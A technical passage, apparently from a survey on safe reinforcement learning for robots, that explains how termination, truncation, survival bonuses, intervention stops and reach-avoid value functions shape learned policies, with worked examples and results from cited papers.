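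Over an episode, the first part of the term sums to roughly the final h minus the initial h, much as in potential-based shaping. The κh part does not cancel and is a living reward for every step within the limits, so it can change the best policy. In a task that ends at a goal, it could make the agent delay reaching the goal.

The published tests avoid this problem because each task is to keep doing something, either balancing a pole or running as fast as possible. Learning converged 1.4 to 2.8 times faster with the added term. Over ten seeds, a simulated humanoid with the exponential version learned 1.56 times faster and used 49% of the energy to reach the same kinetic energy, while the quadratic version was no worse than the original reward. On a real four-legged robot, the policy with the added term followed commands without falling, while the original policy fell even after twice as much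 training. Nilaksh and colleagues tuned the shape of h with a grid search, which may account for some of the gain. For the simulated runners, they measured speed and energy rather than violations, and they state that the method does not guarantee safety during or after training.

Kushwaha and Biron's 2025 review confirms that limitation, describing barrier terms in the reward as a soft mechanism whose weight can be too low to prevent violations or so high that the policy becomes overcautious. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yun, Li and Azizan instead build the constraint into the policy, which can then only output actions that keep a safe escape available.

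Guerrier and colleagues also tried a barrier-based reward on their wheeled robot. Near the obstacle, it penalised the difference between the robot's action and the one a safety filter would have chosen. Over ten seeds, the robot learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. Their reward differs from Nilaksh and colleagues', and the robot still had to find a goal that gave no reward until the robot reached it. The robot learned to do both when the filter corrected its actions early in training and was gradually phased out.

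## Ending the episode when a safety limit is broken

A designer can end the episode when the agent breaks a limit, instead of setting a penalty for failure. The agent then loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. A walking robot that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99 can expect a discounted total of 100, so it loses about 100 if a fall ends the episode.

### What the agent loses

The size of this hidden penalty depends on how well the agent is doing. A robot that earns only 0.1 per step loses 10 by falling. An untrained robot that would fall within five steps anyway loses less than 5, so the penalty is weakest early in training, when falls are most common.

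Step penalties reverse the effect, which is why the agent in the corridor goes from cell 2 into the drop. If the designer adds a constant b to every reward, falling is worth 1.9(b − 1) and walking to the goal is worth 3.439(b − 1), so walking is better once b is above 1. But staying in the corridor forever is then worth 10(b − 1), so the agent stays there unless reaching the goal gives a large enough bonus. Adding a constant suits tasks with no final goal, such as walking at a set speed.

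Designers of walking robots routinely add a constant reward for each step that does not end the episode. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), this reward is 0.2, and an episode ends if the simulated rat's trunk touches the ground or its body tilts by more than 45°. *HuMBLE* also adds a constant, partly to keep the total reward positive.

*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo et al., 2024) combines a bonus with clipping. At each step, its four-legged robot earns its speed in the commanded direction plus 0.5, and any negative total is raised to zero. A robot that drifts backwards at 0.3 metres per second therefore earns 0.2 instead of −0.3. Because the reward is never negative, ending the episode early cannot increase the robot's total reward. However, every backward speed above 0.5 earns zero, so the reward no longer favours slowing down from 1 to 0.6.

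### Stopping once the budget is spent

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) use termination to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The state includes the cost so far. When that cost exceeds the budget, the agent receives a one-off termination reward r_e and moves to an absorbing state.

They prove that in deterministic tasks with a fixed time limit, both problems have the same best policy if r_e is low enough. A policy that stays within the budget follows the same path in both problems and earns the same total. A policy that exceeds the budget earns what it collects before the violation, plus r_e. Lowering r_e reduces only the totals of unsafe policies, so when r_e is low enough, the best safe policy earns more than any unsafe one. In the corridor without discounting, falling from cell 2 earns −2 + r_e and walking earns −4,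 so r_e must be below −2. The general proof therefore requires an explicit penalty as well as termination.

Early termination can save data, because the agent doesn't have to learn how to act in states it should never enter. For tasks where the agent can't leave the unsafe states, Sun and colleagues derive a ratio between the worst-case losses during learning with and without termination. By their ratio, termination reduces the loss by a factor of at least 2.4 when 60 of 100 states are unsafe. This figure is doubtful because their lower bound for learning without termination comes from tasks with a constraint so loose that every policy satisfies it.

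Termination also limits which states the agent visits. If every contact with lava ends the episode, an agent that starts in the middle of a maze rarely gets far from its starting point. Sun and colleagues added a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps, to help the policy generalise to unfamiliar states. With it, the agent learned to reach the goal without touching lava in 10 of 10 runs on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one. The same base algorithm without the network succeeded in 2 of 10 runs on each maze, and constrained policy optimisation succeeded in 4 of 10 on the easy maze and none on the hard one.

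They also trained three simulated walking robots without the usual survival bonus. The robots learned to walk when falls ended the episode, but not when the episode continued after a fall.

For tasks with a cost budget, Sun and colleagues simplified the method by treating the budget as zero and ending the episode at the first cost. On a car navigation task, this gave higher reward and lower cost than tracking the remaining budget. But it fails if the agent has to spend some of the budget to do the task. In their example, an agent is inside a ring of costly ground that it is allowed to cross once. If the first contact ends every episode, the agent never learns what to do outside the ring.

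### Ending future reward with some probability

A robot with dozens of limits breaks some of them on almost every step early in training. *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) therefore assigns a termination probability δ to a violation instead of ending the episode outright. The learning algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later reward by 1 − δ. The simulation continues, so the agent can still learn how to recover.

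For each limit, the termination probability δ grows with the size of the violation relative to the largest recent one, up to a maximum that the designer chooses. If several limits are broken at once, the largest δ applies. Suppose a joint's torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the largest recent violation exceeded it by 2, and the maximum δ is 0.25. A torque of 3.5 newton-metres exceeds the limit by 0.5, so δ = 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625, and the agent keeps 93.75% of its reward from that step on.

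Chane-Sane and colleagues set the maximum to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for hard foot impacts. For the other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits to walk on flat ground in simulation, using four random seeds:

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all reward | 0 | Not applicable |
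| Maximum probability of 1 for every limit | 0 | Not applicable |
| Penalty-based constrained method (N-P3O) | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The zero in the first row comes from CaT with a stricter termination rule, not from Sun and colleagues' algorithm with its recurrent network, so it does not fully test their method. It does show that immediate termination can prevent learning when the agent can't initially satisfy all the limits at once.

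On a real obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body, CaT succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also expressed the commanded speed as a constraint succeeded in 91% but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Most of the difference came from climbing stairs sideways, which the first version often did not attempt.

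In *SoloParkour*, a real robot with a depth camera succeeded in 85% of its attempts to climb, leap and crawl, over two seeds. When the researchers removed CaT from the camera-based training stage, the simulated robot got further but broke its limits much more often. The real robot probably exceeded its battery's current limit, which was not among the constraints.

Other designers end the episode itself at random. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), when a robot tilts past 63°, the episode has a 1% chance of ending on each step, which gives the robot 100 steps on average to regain its balance. *Stubborn* (2026) uses the same idea to teach humanoid robots to get up after a fall, and the risk of termination stops once the robot is back within its limits. With a 1% chance per step, about 37% of episodes last beyond 100 steps if the robot stays down. Unlike CaT, this method collects no more data from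 an episode after ending it.

### Survival as a constraint

CaT works in practice, but its designers did not identify the exact constrained problem it solves. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem for a general version of CaT. In this version, each state-action pair has a continuation probability α, which is 1 if the agent breaks no limit and lower otherwise. The reward r becomes αr and the discount factor γ becomes αγ. If α = 1 − δ, this is CaT's objective up to a constant factor.

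At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps. If the agent breaks a limit on every step and α is 0.9, the discount factor becomes 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and the horizon shrinks to about 9 steps. A reward of 1 per step then gives a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 8.3 instead of 100.

With a reward of −1 per step, the same calculation gives −8.3 for constant violations and −100 for perfect behaviour, so an agent that maximises return will break the limit. Milosevic and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative.

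The constraint comes from treating discounting as a random stopping time T, where T = t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. At each step, the agent survives with probability α. Let B be 1 if it survives every step up to and including T, and 0 otherwise. The average of B × r, where r is the reward at time T, is the transformed return multiplied by 1 − γ. The constrained problem is to maximise this average while keeping the survival probability, P(B = 1), at or above a chosen level ρ.

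The usual way to handle a constraint is to add it to the objective with a weight η:

average of (B × r) + η × [P(B = 1) − ρ].

Since B is either 0 or 1, P(B = 1) is just the average of B. The expression therefore equals

average of [B × (r + η)] − ηρ.

The last term is the same for every policy, so adding a constant η to every reward has the same effect as giving survival a weight of η. A survival bonus is therefore a way to enforce the constraint.

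For example, suppose a careful policy earns a reward of 0.5 per step and never breaks a limit, which gives it a value of 50. A reckless policy earns 8 per step with α = 0.9 throughout, which gives it a value of 66. Adding 0.2 to every reward raises the careful policy's value to 70 but the reckless policy's only to 67.7, so the careful policy now ranks higher. Without termination, the constant would have added 20 to both values and left their ranking unchanged.

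This result qualifies Chane-Sane and colleagues' claim that rewards with a lower limit can be assumed non-negative without loss of generality. A designer can add a constant to make them non-negative, but the size of the constant affects how cautious the best policy is.

The constraint is weaker than a limit that must hold at every step. A policy that acts safely for 300 steps and then always fails still has a survival probability of about 95% at γ = 0.99, because T usually comes before the failure. A low α also discourages an action without preventing it. Milosevic and colleagues recommend adding a safety filter or a similar mechanism when an unsafe action must never occur.

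### Ending decisions or only reward

A violation can end the decision process, so that the agent makes no further choices, or it can only stop further reward from counting while the agent continues to act. Milosevic and colleagues call the first an absorbing state and the second virtual termination. Both are ways of calculating the objective, and neither resets the simulator.

For rewards alone, both give the same learning target, α(r + γQ), where Q is the estimated value of the next action in the next state. If r is 1, Q is 50 and γ is 0.99, the target is 50.5 without a violation and 45.45 with one when α = 0.9. Sun and colleagues' termination with r_e = −1 gives a target of r + r_e = 0, because it adds no value from later steps.

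Ending the decision process and ending only reward credit give different targets when the algorithm also penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy, as many algorithms do to keep actions varied or updates small. If the decision process ends, future penalties end with it, so they belong inside the target and shrink with α. With a penalty of 0.2 for the next action, the target becomes 0.9 × (1 + 0.99 × 49.8) = 45.27. If only reward credit ends, the penalties continue at the ordinary discount. They stay out of the target, which remains 45.45, and the algorithm applies them when it updates the policy.

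In the absorbing-state version, these penalties act like negative rewards at each step, which the agent can avoid by failing. Ordinary soft actor-critic can safely omit a constant penalty, but here even a constant can change the best policy. Omitting it reduced the average reward of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, from 2,779 to 1,895, with large differences between seeds. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the reward rose slightly, from 2,608 to 2,722.

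### Walking with 90 muscles

Milosevic and colleagues tested virtual termination on simulated human bodies that had to walk naturally without recorded human motion to copy. The reward was 1 minus muscle effort. Limits on speed, ground impact, joint torque and the share of active muscles determined α.

They compared it with effort weight adaptation (EWA), which raises the weight on muscle effort while the agent performs well and lowers it otherwise. Each method trained for 100 million steps with three seeds. The table gives the best average gait match, a score for how closely the joint movements and ground forces resemble human measurements, and when it occurred:

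| Model | Virtual termination | EWA |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% at 4 million steps | 75.8% at 20 million |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% at 31 million | 69.3% at 41 million |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% at 21 million | 64.6% at 90 million |

The two methods produced similar gaits, but virtual termination trained more steadily and reached its best result earlier. Milosevic and colleagues caution that the time to the best result does not measure how fast each method converges, because neither method trains on the gait match and the score can fall after its peak. They also searched for the limits that gave the best match, so virtual termination still needed considerable tuning.

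The reward has no separate survival bonus because the 1 in it already rewards survival. To test whether this was enough, the 22-muscle model was also trained for survival alone. Its survival probability was 0.68, compared with 0.69 under the ordinary reward, and its violations were larger. A stronger survival incentive would therefore probably not have helped on that model.

### Where survival does not match a budget

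A survival constraint can't generally replace a budget for total violation. In these experiments, the episode continues after each step with probability α = e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation at that step and λ sets how quickly the probability falls as c grows. If G is the total violation up to time T, the probability of surviving to T is the average of e^(−λG), while a budget limits the average of G.

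Suppose λ is 0.9 and a policy has a 10% chance of a total violation of 10 and a 90% chance of none. Its survival probability is about 0.9 and its average violation is 1. If the rare violation were 1,000 instead, the survival probability would barely change, but the average violation would be 100.

The two measures agree if G follows an exponential distribution. A budget of d then corresponds to a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + λd), which is 50% for λ = 0.2 and d = 5. Milosevic and colleagues checked whether G was exponential on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark with cost budgets, using policies trained without constraints. The distribution was closest to exponential on Ant and HalfCheetah. It was clearly not exponential on CarButton, in which a car must reach the right buttons while avoiding hazards.

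These are results for four of the tasks after one million steps, over five seeds, with a cost limit of 25:

| Task | Absorbing state: reward | Cost | Virtual termination: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,779 | 0.4 | 829 | 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,608 | 0.2 | 2,021 | 1.6 |
| PointGoal | 25.6 | 57.6 | 15.6 | 59.6 |
| CarButton | 0.1 | 311 | 15.5 | 303 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the absorbing-state version had the highest reward of any method that met the limit, although it left almost the whole budget unused. On CarButton, no method met the limit, but constrained policy optimisation came much closer, with a cost of 41. Changing λ did not help. A very low value gave a reward of 11.3 at a cost of 232, while higher values gave almost no reward.

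The check does not predict every result. In PointGoal, it was inconclusive because the unconstrained policies rarely broke the limits. After three million steps, the absorbing-state version met the limit with a cost of 23.3 and a reward of 18.1. The versions also use different base algorithms, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of ending decisions rather than reward credit.

Even with a perfect choice of λ, α can't reflect how much of the budget the agent has already used if it depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent reaches a crossing where a shortcut has a cost of 1. The shortcut is acceptable if the agent has used none of the budget and forbidden if it has used all of it, but α is the same in both cases. Sun and colleagues avoid this by including the cost so far in the state.

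### The reward on the terminal step

When a violation ends an episode, the violating step still needs a reward, and conventions differ. The simulated rat just goes without its survival bonus on that step. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a one-off terminal reward for a fall. A separate controller takes over when a walking robot leaves a safe region, and the agent earns nothing while that controller acts. If the controller fails to prevent a fall, the agent therefore receives only the terminal reward from the attempt.

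In some widely used walking tasks, an episode ends when the robot becomes "unhealthy", for example by falling. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, described the survival bonus in these tasks as a reward for being healthy after the step. However, according to its *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, earlier versions gave the bonus on every step, including the one on which the robot became unhealthy. Version 5 corrects this.

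A bonus of 1 is small compared with a future worth 100, but it can matter at the start of training. Suppose all value estimates begin at zero and each safe step earns 1. The target for a safe step is 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. If a fall earns the bonus, its target is also 1, so the first update does not favour staying upright. Without the bonus, the fall's target is 0.

Breaking a limit can remain the best choice even after training if the terminal step earns enough reward. Suppose continuing safely is worth 50, while a lunge that breaks a limit immediately earns 60. If termination removes only later reward, the agent lunges. CaT and stochastic decision horizons avoid this by also reducing the current reward, so a violation with α = 0 earns nothing.

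*LEAP* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to navigate, instead combines a penalty of 0.002 per step with a penalty of 2.5 for a fall. It also rewards progress towards the goal, but leaves that term out on the step where the robot falls, because the remaining distance then counts as infinite. The robot therefore keeps the progress reward it has already earned, but this can't exceed 1, so the fall penalty outweighs it. The fall penalty also equals 1,250 per-step penalties, so the robot can't gain by falling early unless it would otherwise take more than 1,250 further steps.

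## Time limits, interventions and resets

Many simulated episodes reach their time limit while the robot is still walking. If the program records this truncation as a termination, the algorithm values the robot's last state as though the robot had fallen.

### How the error spreads

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step forever and γ is 0.99, so every state has a value of 100. If the algorithm treats a time limit as termination, the last state before the limit gets a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The state before it gets 1.99, the state ten steps from the limit gets 9.6, and a state 100 steps away gets only 63.

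The agent usually can't observe how much time is left, so its value estimates blend these targets. If all states look alike and the limit is 100 steps, one update in 100 uses a target of 1 and the rest use 1 + 0.99V, so the estimate V settles at about 50 instead of the correct 100. With a limit of 1,000 steps, it settles at about 91. The error also weakens the deterrent against falling, because under the 100-step limit a robot that should lose 100 by falling appears to lose only about 50.

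With step penalties, the same mistake makes waiting look better than it is. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, staying in cell 2 forever has a value of −10, and walking to the goal has a value of −3.439. Suppose an agent stays in cell 2 for whole episodes of four steps, and the time limit counts as termination. One update in four then leaves out all later penalties. The estimate for staying settles at −3.08, which is higher than the value of walking to the goal, so a greedy agent keeps standing still.

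### The right target for each ending

Zehnder (2026) distinguishes the following cases in *rl-triton*, a software library for these calculations. Here r is the last reward, s′ is the next state and V is the value estimate.

| Event | Target for the last step |
|---|---|
| Episode continues | r + γV(s′) |
| Termination | r |
| Truncation | r + γV(s′), where s′ is the state before any reset |
| Batch of data ends in mid-episode | r + γV(s′) |

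Many programs reset the environment immediately after a truncation, so the next state in memory belongs to a new episode. If that starting state were worth 20, using it would give a target of 20.8 instead of 100. The program has to save the last state of the old episode, or its value, separately.

Algorithms that add up errors over several steps need a second precaution. PPO usually evaluates an action by summing the one-step errors r + γV(s′) − V(s) from that action onwards, multiplying each error by γλ for every step of delay, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The sum must stop at both terminations and truncations, or it will include errors from the next episode. The program therefore needs one flag that removes the next state's value at terminations only, and another that stops the sum at both terminations and truncations.

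With a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and correct state values of 100, the temporal-difference error at a truncated step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. If the step is wrongly flagged as a termination, the next state's value is replaced by 0 and the error becomes −99. Under generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, that error lowers the advantage estimate of an action ten steps earlier by about 54, although nothing went wrong.

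### When the clock is part of the task

Some time limits are part of the task. If a robot has exactly 100 steps to collect as many objects as it can, nothing counts after the last step, so the episode should terminate there. The value of a state then depends on how much time is left. In 2018, Fabio Pardo and colleagues argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent should receive the remaining time as part of its state. For limits that exist only to make training convenient, they recommended bootstrapping from the last state.

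The choice affects behaviour as well as accuracy. A robot that can see a real deadline has reason to take risks just before it, like the racing car at its finish line. If the robot will later run without a deadline, bootstrapping is the better choice. The designer can still tune the limit to help exploration.

Some methods train on complete observed returns and so have nothing to bootstrap from. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh et al. (2026) use such returns to train PPO's value network before reinforcement learning starts, and let these episodes run past the usual limit until the missing reward is negligible. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, 459 extra steps leave an error of at most 1 in the return. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, the longer episodes cut the number of steps needed by 10.4%.

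### Stops by an expert

When a supervisor presses an emergency stop, the episode ends even though the task could have continued. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* studies such stops in Lunar Lander and other simulated tasks. A trained policy stands in for the expert, so the experiments involve no people or real robots. The agent starts from a policy that imitates the expert and receives a penalty of 1 for each stop. Its objective also favours varying its actions and staying close to the starting policy.

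These extra terms can explain why agents avoided stops even when the penalty was zero. If the terms add up to 0.05 per step, their discounted sum over all future steps is 5 at γ = 0.99. A stop marked as termination forfeits that 5, which is five times the ordinary penalty. The agent then gives up landing to avoid losing this reward.

The remedy is to use −1 + γV(s′) instead of −1 as the target for a stop. With this target, the agent landed successfully in 99% of tests. The paper doesn't report a zero-penalty run with truncation, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the flag. Truncation still has theoretical support, because it leaves the task's transition probabilities unchanged, and an agent with no penalty should then keep its starting policy.

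Correct targets can't make up for data that the agent never collects because an episode was stopped. Success fell to 78% when the expert stopped 98% of episodes that needed no stop, but stayed at 98% when the expert missed 98% of the moments that called for one. False stops prevent the agent from observing what would have followed, whereas missed stops only weaken the signal.

Avoiding interventions may not be enough to define the task. In one test, the expert intervened only when a lander descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, while an agent that also stayed close to its starting policy landed.

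### Crashes followed by a reset

*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) trains a one-tenth-scale car to race around a track without human help. When the car hits a wall, a separate controller backs it away, and the learned policy resumes driving within seconds. A crash therefore delays the car but doesn't end the task.

On one simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average, and states far from a crash were worth about 26. If driving after recovery is also worth 26, there are three ways to value it at the moment of the crash:

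| Treatment | Value added to the crash reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Termination | 0 |
| Time-out, as if recovery were instant | 0.99 × 26 = 25.7 |
| ReBound, discounted for the whole recovery | 0.99³⁹ × 26 = 17.6 |

Treating the crash as termination adds a hidden penalty of 17.6, while the penalty the researchers chose is at most 3 on this track. The hidden penalty grows as recovery gets faster, and would be 23.3 if recovery took 10 steps.

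ReBound also subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every step, including the recovery steps. This "centring" shifts all values by the same amount, so the network doesn't have to represent a large number common to every state. The shift is harmless here because nothing ends the task. The table gives the average test return over five seeds, with the share of tests that ended in a collision:

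| Simulated track | Termination | Time-out | ReBound | ReBound without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) | 47.4 (50%) |
| Moscow Raceway | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) | 130.6 (97%) |
| Oschersleben | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) | 83.9 (93%) |

The correct discount alone did no better than termination, so the improvement also depends on centring. Treating recovery as instant performed worst, because the small explicit penalty was then the only consequence of crashing.

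The hidden penalty didn't make the car more careful. Honda and colleagues found that the value network smoothed out the sharp drop in return just before a crash, where accuracy mattered most. ReBound's target has a shallower drop, which the network fitted better.

ReBound is less reliable with other algorithms. With soft actor-critic, it raised the return on two tracks but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben. On a real track, the car trained with ReBound averaged 2.0 metres per second and the car trained with termination averaged 1.4, but each method had only one training run. ReBound also assumes that the car can recover from every crash. A crash that destroys the car is a real termination, and the designer still has to choose its penalty.

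### Short episodes and relabelled data

Correct termination can still harm learning by making episodes short. Hindsight relabelling reuses a failed attempt by changing the stored request to match the outcome the agent achieved. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested a version in which the request is a preference, such as how much speed matters relative to energy use. If a one-legged robot shuffles forward and falls, relabelling treats that brief shuffle as the trade-off the robot was asked to make.

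On this robot, relabelling lowered the final score by 2.86 standard deviations when falls ended the episode. When episodes continued after a fall, the drop was 0.51 standard deviations and not clearly different from zero. Termination therefore made the drop larger, but it wasn't the root cause, because two tasks that never end early were among the worst affected.

Bonin and colleagues attribute the harm to the value network training on an ever narrower range of preferences. To fix this, they blend three parts of the original preference with one part of the achieved one. This undid the harm in 16 of the 19 combinations of algorithm and task where relabelling had hurt. The study covers only preferences, so it doesn't show that relabelling goals has the same problem.

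### Cutting off unproductive reasoning

Designers of language-model agents sometimes cut training episodes short. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve puzzles by asking questions, rewarding them only at the end. A model that loses track of what it has learned may ask useless questions for many turns. Its eventual failure then also counts against its good early questions.

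Suppose a good question raises the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, but the model then makes no further progress and fails. Without discounting and with λ = 1, the question's credit is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, so training discourages it. If the episode instead stops when progress stalls, and the algorithm uses the estimate of 0.5 in place of the final outcome, the credit is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Treating the stop as a termination with no reward would make the credit −0.3 again.

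In one puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter model had to identify hidden circuits from a list of candidates. Zou and colleagues compared several rules for cutting episodes, all with PPO:

| Rule for cutting | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| Three turns in a row eliminate no candidate | 77.8% |
| Random, 10% chance per turn | 69.0% |
| Random, 20% chance per turn | 57.5% |
| Random, 50% chance per turn | 13.2% |

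Even cutting episodes short at random helped when it was done rarely, which suggests that long, useless endings were hurting training. Frequent cuts also removed productive turns, so early questions rarely got credit for the answers they would have led to. In a task about film preferences, cutting after two turns of declining accuracy raised the score from 42% to 49%, but waiting for seven such turns gave no gain.

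Cutting also improved results with GRPO and GSPO, two algorithms that don't learn a value function. Keeping the value estimate at the cut can't explain those gains, so part of the benefit probably comes from not training on the useless turns.

### Auditing the termination flags

A wrong flag rarely crashes a program. Zehnder warns that such errors often produce finite, plausible numbers, and checks every calculation against a slow, simple implementation. A short audit can go as follows:

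1. List everything that can end an episode, including interventions, resets and the end of a data batch. For each, decide whether the task could have gone on.
2. Print a few stored transitions of each kind. Check both flags, and check that the next state comes from before the reset.
3. Set every value estimate to 100, the reward to 1 and γ to 0.99. The target should be 1 at a termination and 100 at a truncation.
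4. Train on a task that pays 1 per step forever, with two different time limits. Both runs should give values near 100.
5. Set the penalty for interventions to zero and fine-tune a policy that already works. It should not learn to avoid them.

If the program relabels goals, it must also recalculate the termination flags, since a state that ends the task under one goal may not end it under another.

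Some errors also show up during ordinary training:

| Symptom | Likely error |
|---|---|
| With positive rewards, a longer time limit alone raises the value estimates | Time limit treated as termination |
| One-step errors are large at the time limit and small elsewhere | Time limit treated as termination, or next state taken from the new episode |
| Interventions become rarer while success without the expert falls | Interventions treated as termination |
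| Value estimates stay high just before a fatal failure | Failure treated as truncation |

In the example with a reward of 1 per step, doubling the limit from 100 to 200 steps would raise the wrong estimate from 50 to 67. Test episodes should run longer than training episodes, because a policy can score well up to the training limit and fail soon after.

A learning curve that rises and then collapses is weaker evidence of a wrong flag. ReBound without centring showed this pattern on the laboratory track, although its targets handled every crash correctly.

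## Learning to reach a goal within a safe set

When an agent maximizes a sum of rewards, the designer has to balance the reward for reaching the goal against the penalties for each step and for failure. A poor balance makes the agent loiter beside the goal or walk into a drop. A reach-avoid value function doesn't need this balance because it measures only how close the agent can get to the goal before violating a safety constraint.

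### Scoring the closest safe approach

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) describes the task with two functions of the state, called margins. The target margin l(s) is zero or negative in the target set and positive outside it. The safety margin g(s) is positive in the failure set and zero or negative outside it. Each point along a trajectory has a number, which is the larger of the current l and the highest g so far. The trajectory's score is the lowest of these numbers, and V(s) is the lowest score the agent can achieve from state s.

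Once the agent has failed, every later number is positive, so arriving afterwards doesn't help. V(s) is therefore zero or negative exactly when the agent can reach the target without failing first. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max{ g(s), min[ l(s), min over actions of V(s′) ] }.

In the corridor, let l be −1 in cell 6 and the distance to cell 6 elsewhere, and let g be 1 in the drop and −1 elsewhere. V is then −1 in cells 2 to 6. It is 5 in cell 1, where the agent can never get any closer to the goal. Going left from cell 2 is clearly the worst action, although the designer has set no penalty for failure. But staying in cell 2 ties with going right, because both lead to a cell where V is −1.

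The equation also has false solutions. Suppose a wall separates cells 4 and 5, so the agent can't reach the goal. Values of −1 in cells 2 to 4 still satisfy the equation, since the agent can stay in each of them.

### What discounting repairs and distorts

Hsu and colleagues remove the false solutions with a discounted update:

V(s) ← (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ max{ g(s), min[ l(s), min over actions of V(s′) ] }.

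The discounted update treats the episode as if it could end at any step with probability 1 − γ, leaving the agent with the score of its present state. The update is a contraction because taking the maximum or minimum of each of two estimates and the same fixed number never widens the gap between them. Choosing the best action doesn't widen the largest gap either, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it. With the wall in place and γ = 0.9, a false estimate of −1 in cell 4 rises to −0.7 after one sweep and turns positive after four.

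Without the wall, cell 6 keeps its value of −1. Updating cell 5 and then cell 4 gives

- cell 5: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × max{ −1, min[1, −1] } = −0.8
- cell 4: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × max{ −1, min[2, −0.8] } = −0.52

The same calculation gives −0.17 for cell 3 and 0.25 for cell 2. The positive value wrongly marks cell 2 as a state from which the agent can't safely reach the goal. The greedy policy is still correct in cell 2, because cell 3 has the lowest value within reach, but a safety filter that relied on the sign would reject it.

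Hsu and colleagues prove that this bias is always conservative, since discounting can remove states from the reach-avoid set but can't add any. Under mild conditions, the discounted set grows towards the true one as γ approaches 1. Cell 2 enters the discounted set once γ exceeds about 0.922. The scale of the margin also matters. Dividing the distances outside the goal by 10 would change cell 2's value at γ = 0.9 to −0.57.

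*Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) removes the bias by multiplying the margins at step t by γ^t, which shrinks them without changing their sign. The update is still a contraction, and the reach-avoid set is exact for any γ. With Hsu and colleagues' sign convention, cell 2 would have a value of −0.66. But a state 100 steps from the target would have a value of about −0.00003 at γ = 0.9, so a tiny error in a neural network's estimate could flip the sign.

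In 2021, Hsu and colleagues compared the reach-avoid objective with an ordinary sum of costs. A simulated point moved steadily upwards and had to steer past obstacles into a target. Over 50 runs, reach-avoid learning ended with a higher success rate than the sum with a collision penalty of 1 and converged much faster than the sum with a penalty of 0.1. Its trajectories also stayed further from the obstacles. The two objectives used different discount factors (0.9999 and 0.95), which may explain part of the difference.

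The guarantee of caution holds only when the values are exact. A false success is a state marked as safe from which the learned policy then fails. When neural networks stored the values, the false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars and 20% for a lunar lander. To fix this, Hsu and colleagues simulate the learned policy from the state in question and trust the outcome instead of the network. This eliminates false successes if the simulator is accurate.

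Learning was extremely slow when the discount factor γ started at 0.99, so in several tasks γ started at 0.8 and increased towards 1 in stages.

### Staying at the target, and random outcomes

A reach-avoid score depends only on what happens up to the agent's arrival at a target. If cell 1 were also a target, an agent in cell 2 could step left, succeed, and then slide into the drop. Cell 1 would then be in the reach-avoid set even though it is outside the viability kernel.

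*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* splits the learning into two stages for tasks where the agent must also stay in the target. The first stage finds the part of the target where the agent can safely remain, even against a second policy that supplies disturbances. The second stage learns a reach-avoid value function with that smaller set as its target. With cells 1 and 6 as targets, the first stage would keep only cell 6, and the agent in cell 2 would go right.

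When outcomes are random, the value must be defined differently because reaching the target may never be certain. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses the highest achievable probability of reaching the target within a time limit without first entering the failure set. The designer chooses a threshold, such as 95%, and the reach-avoid set contains the states whose probability exceeds it. The same framework covers staying safe for a whole period if the safe set is used as the target and being in it counts as success only at the time limit.

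### Reaching the goal at the lowest cost

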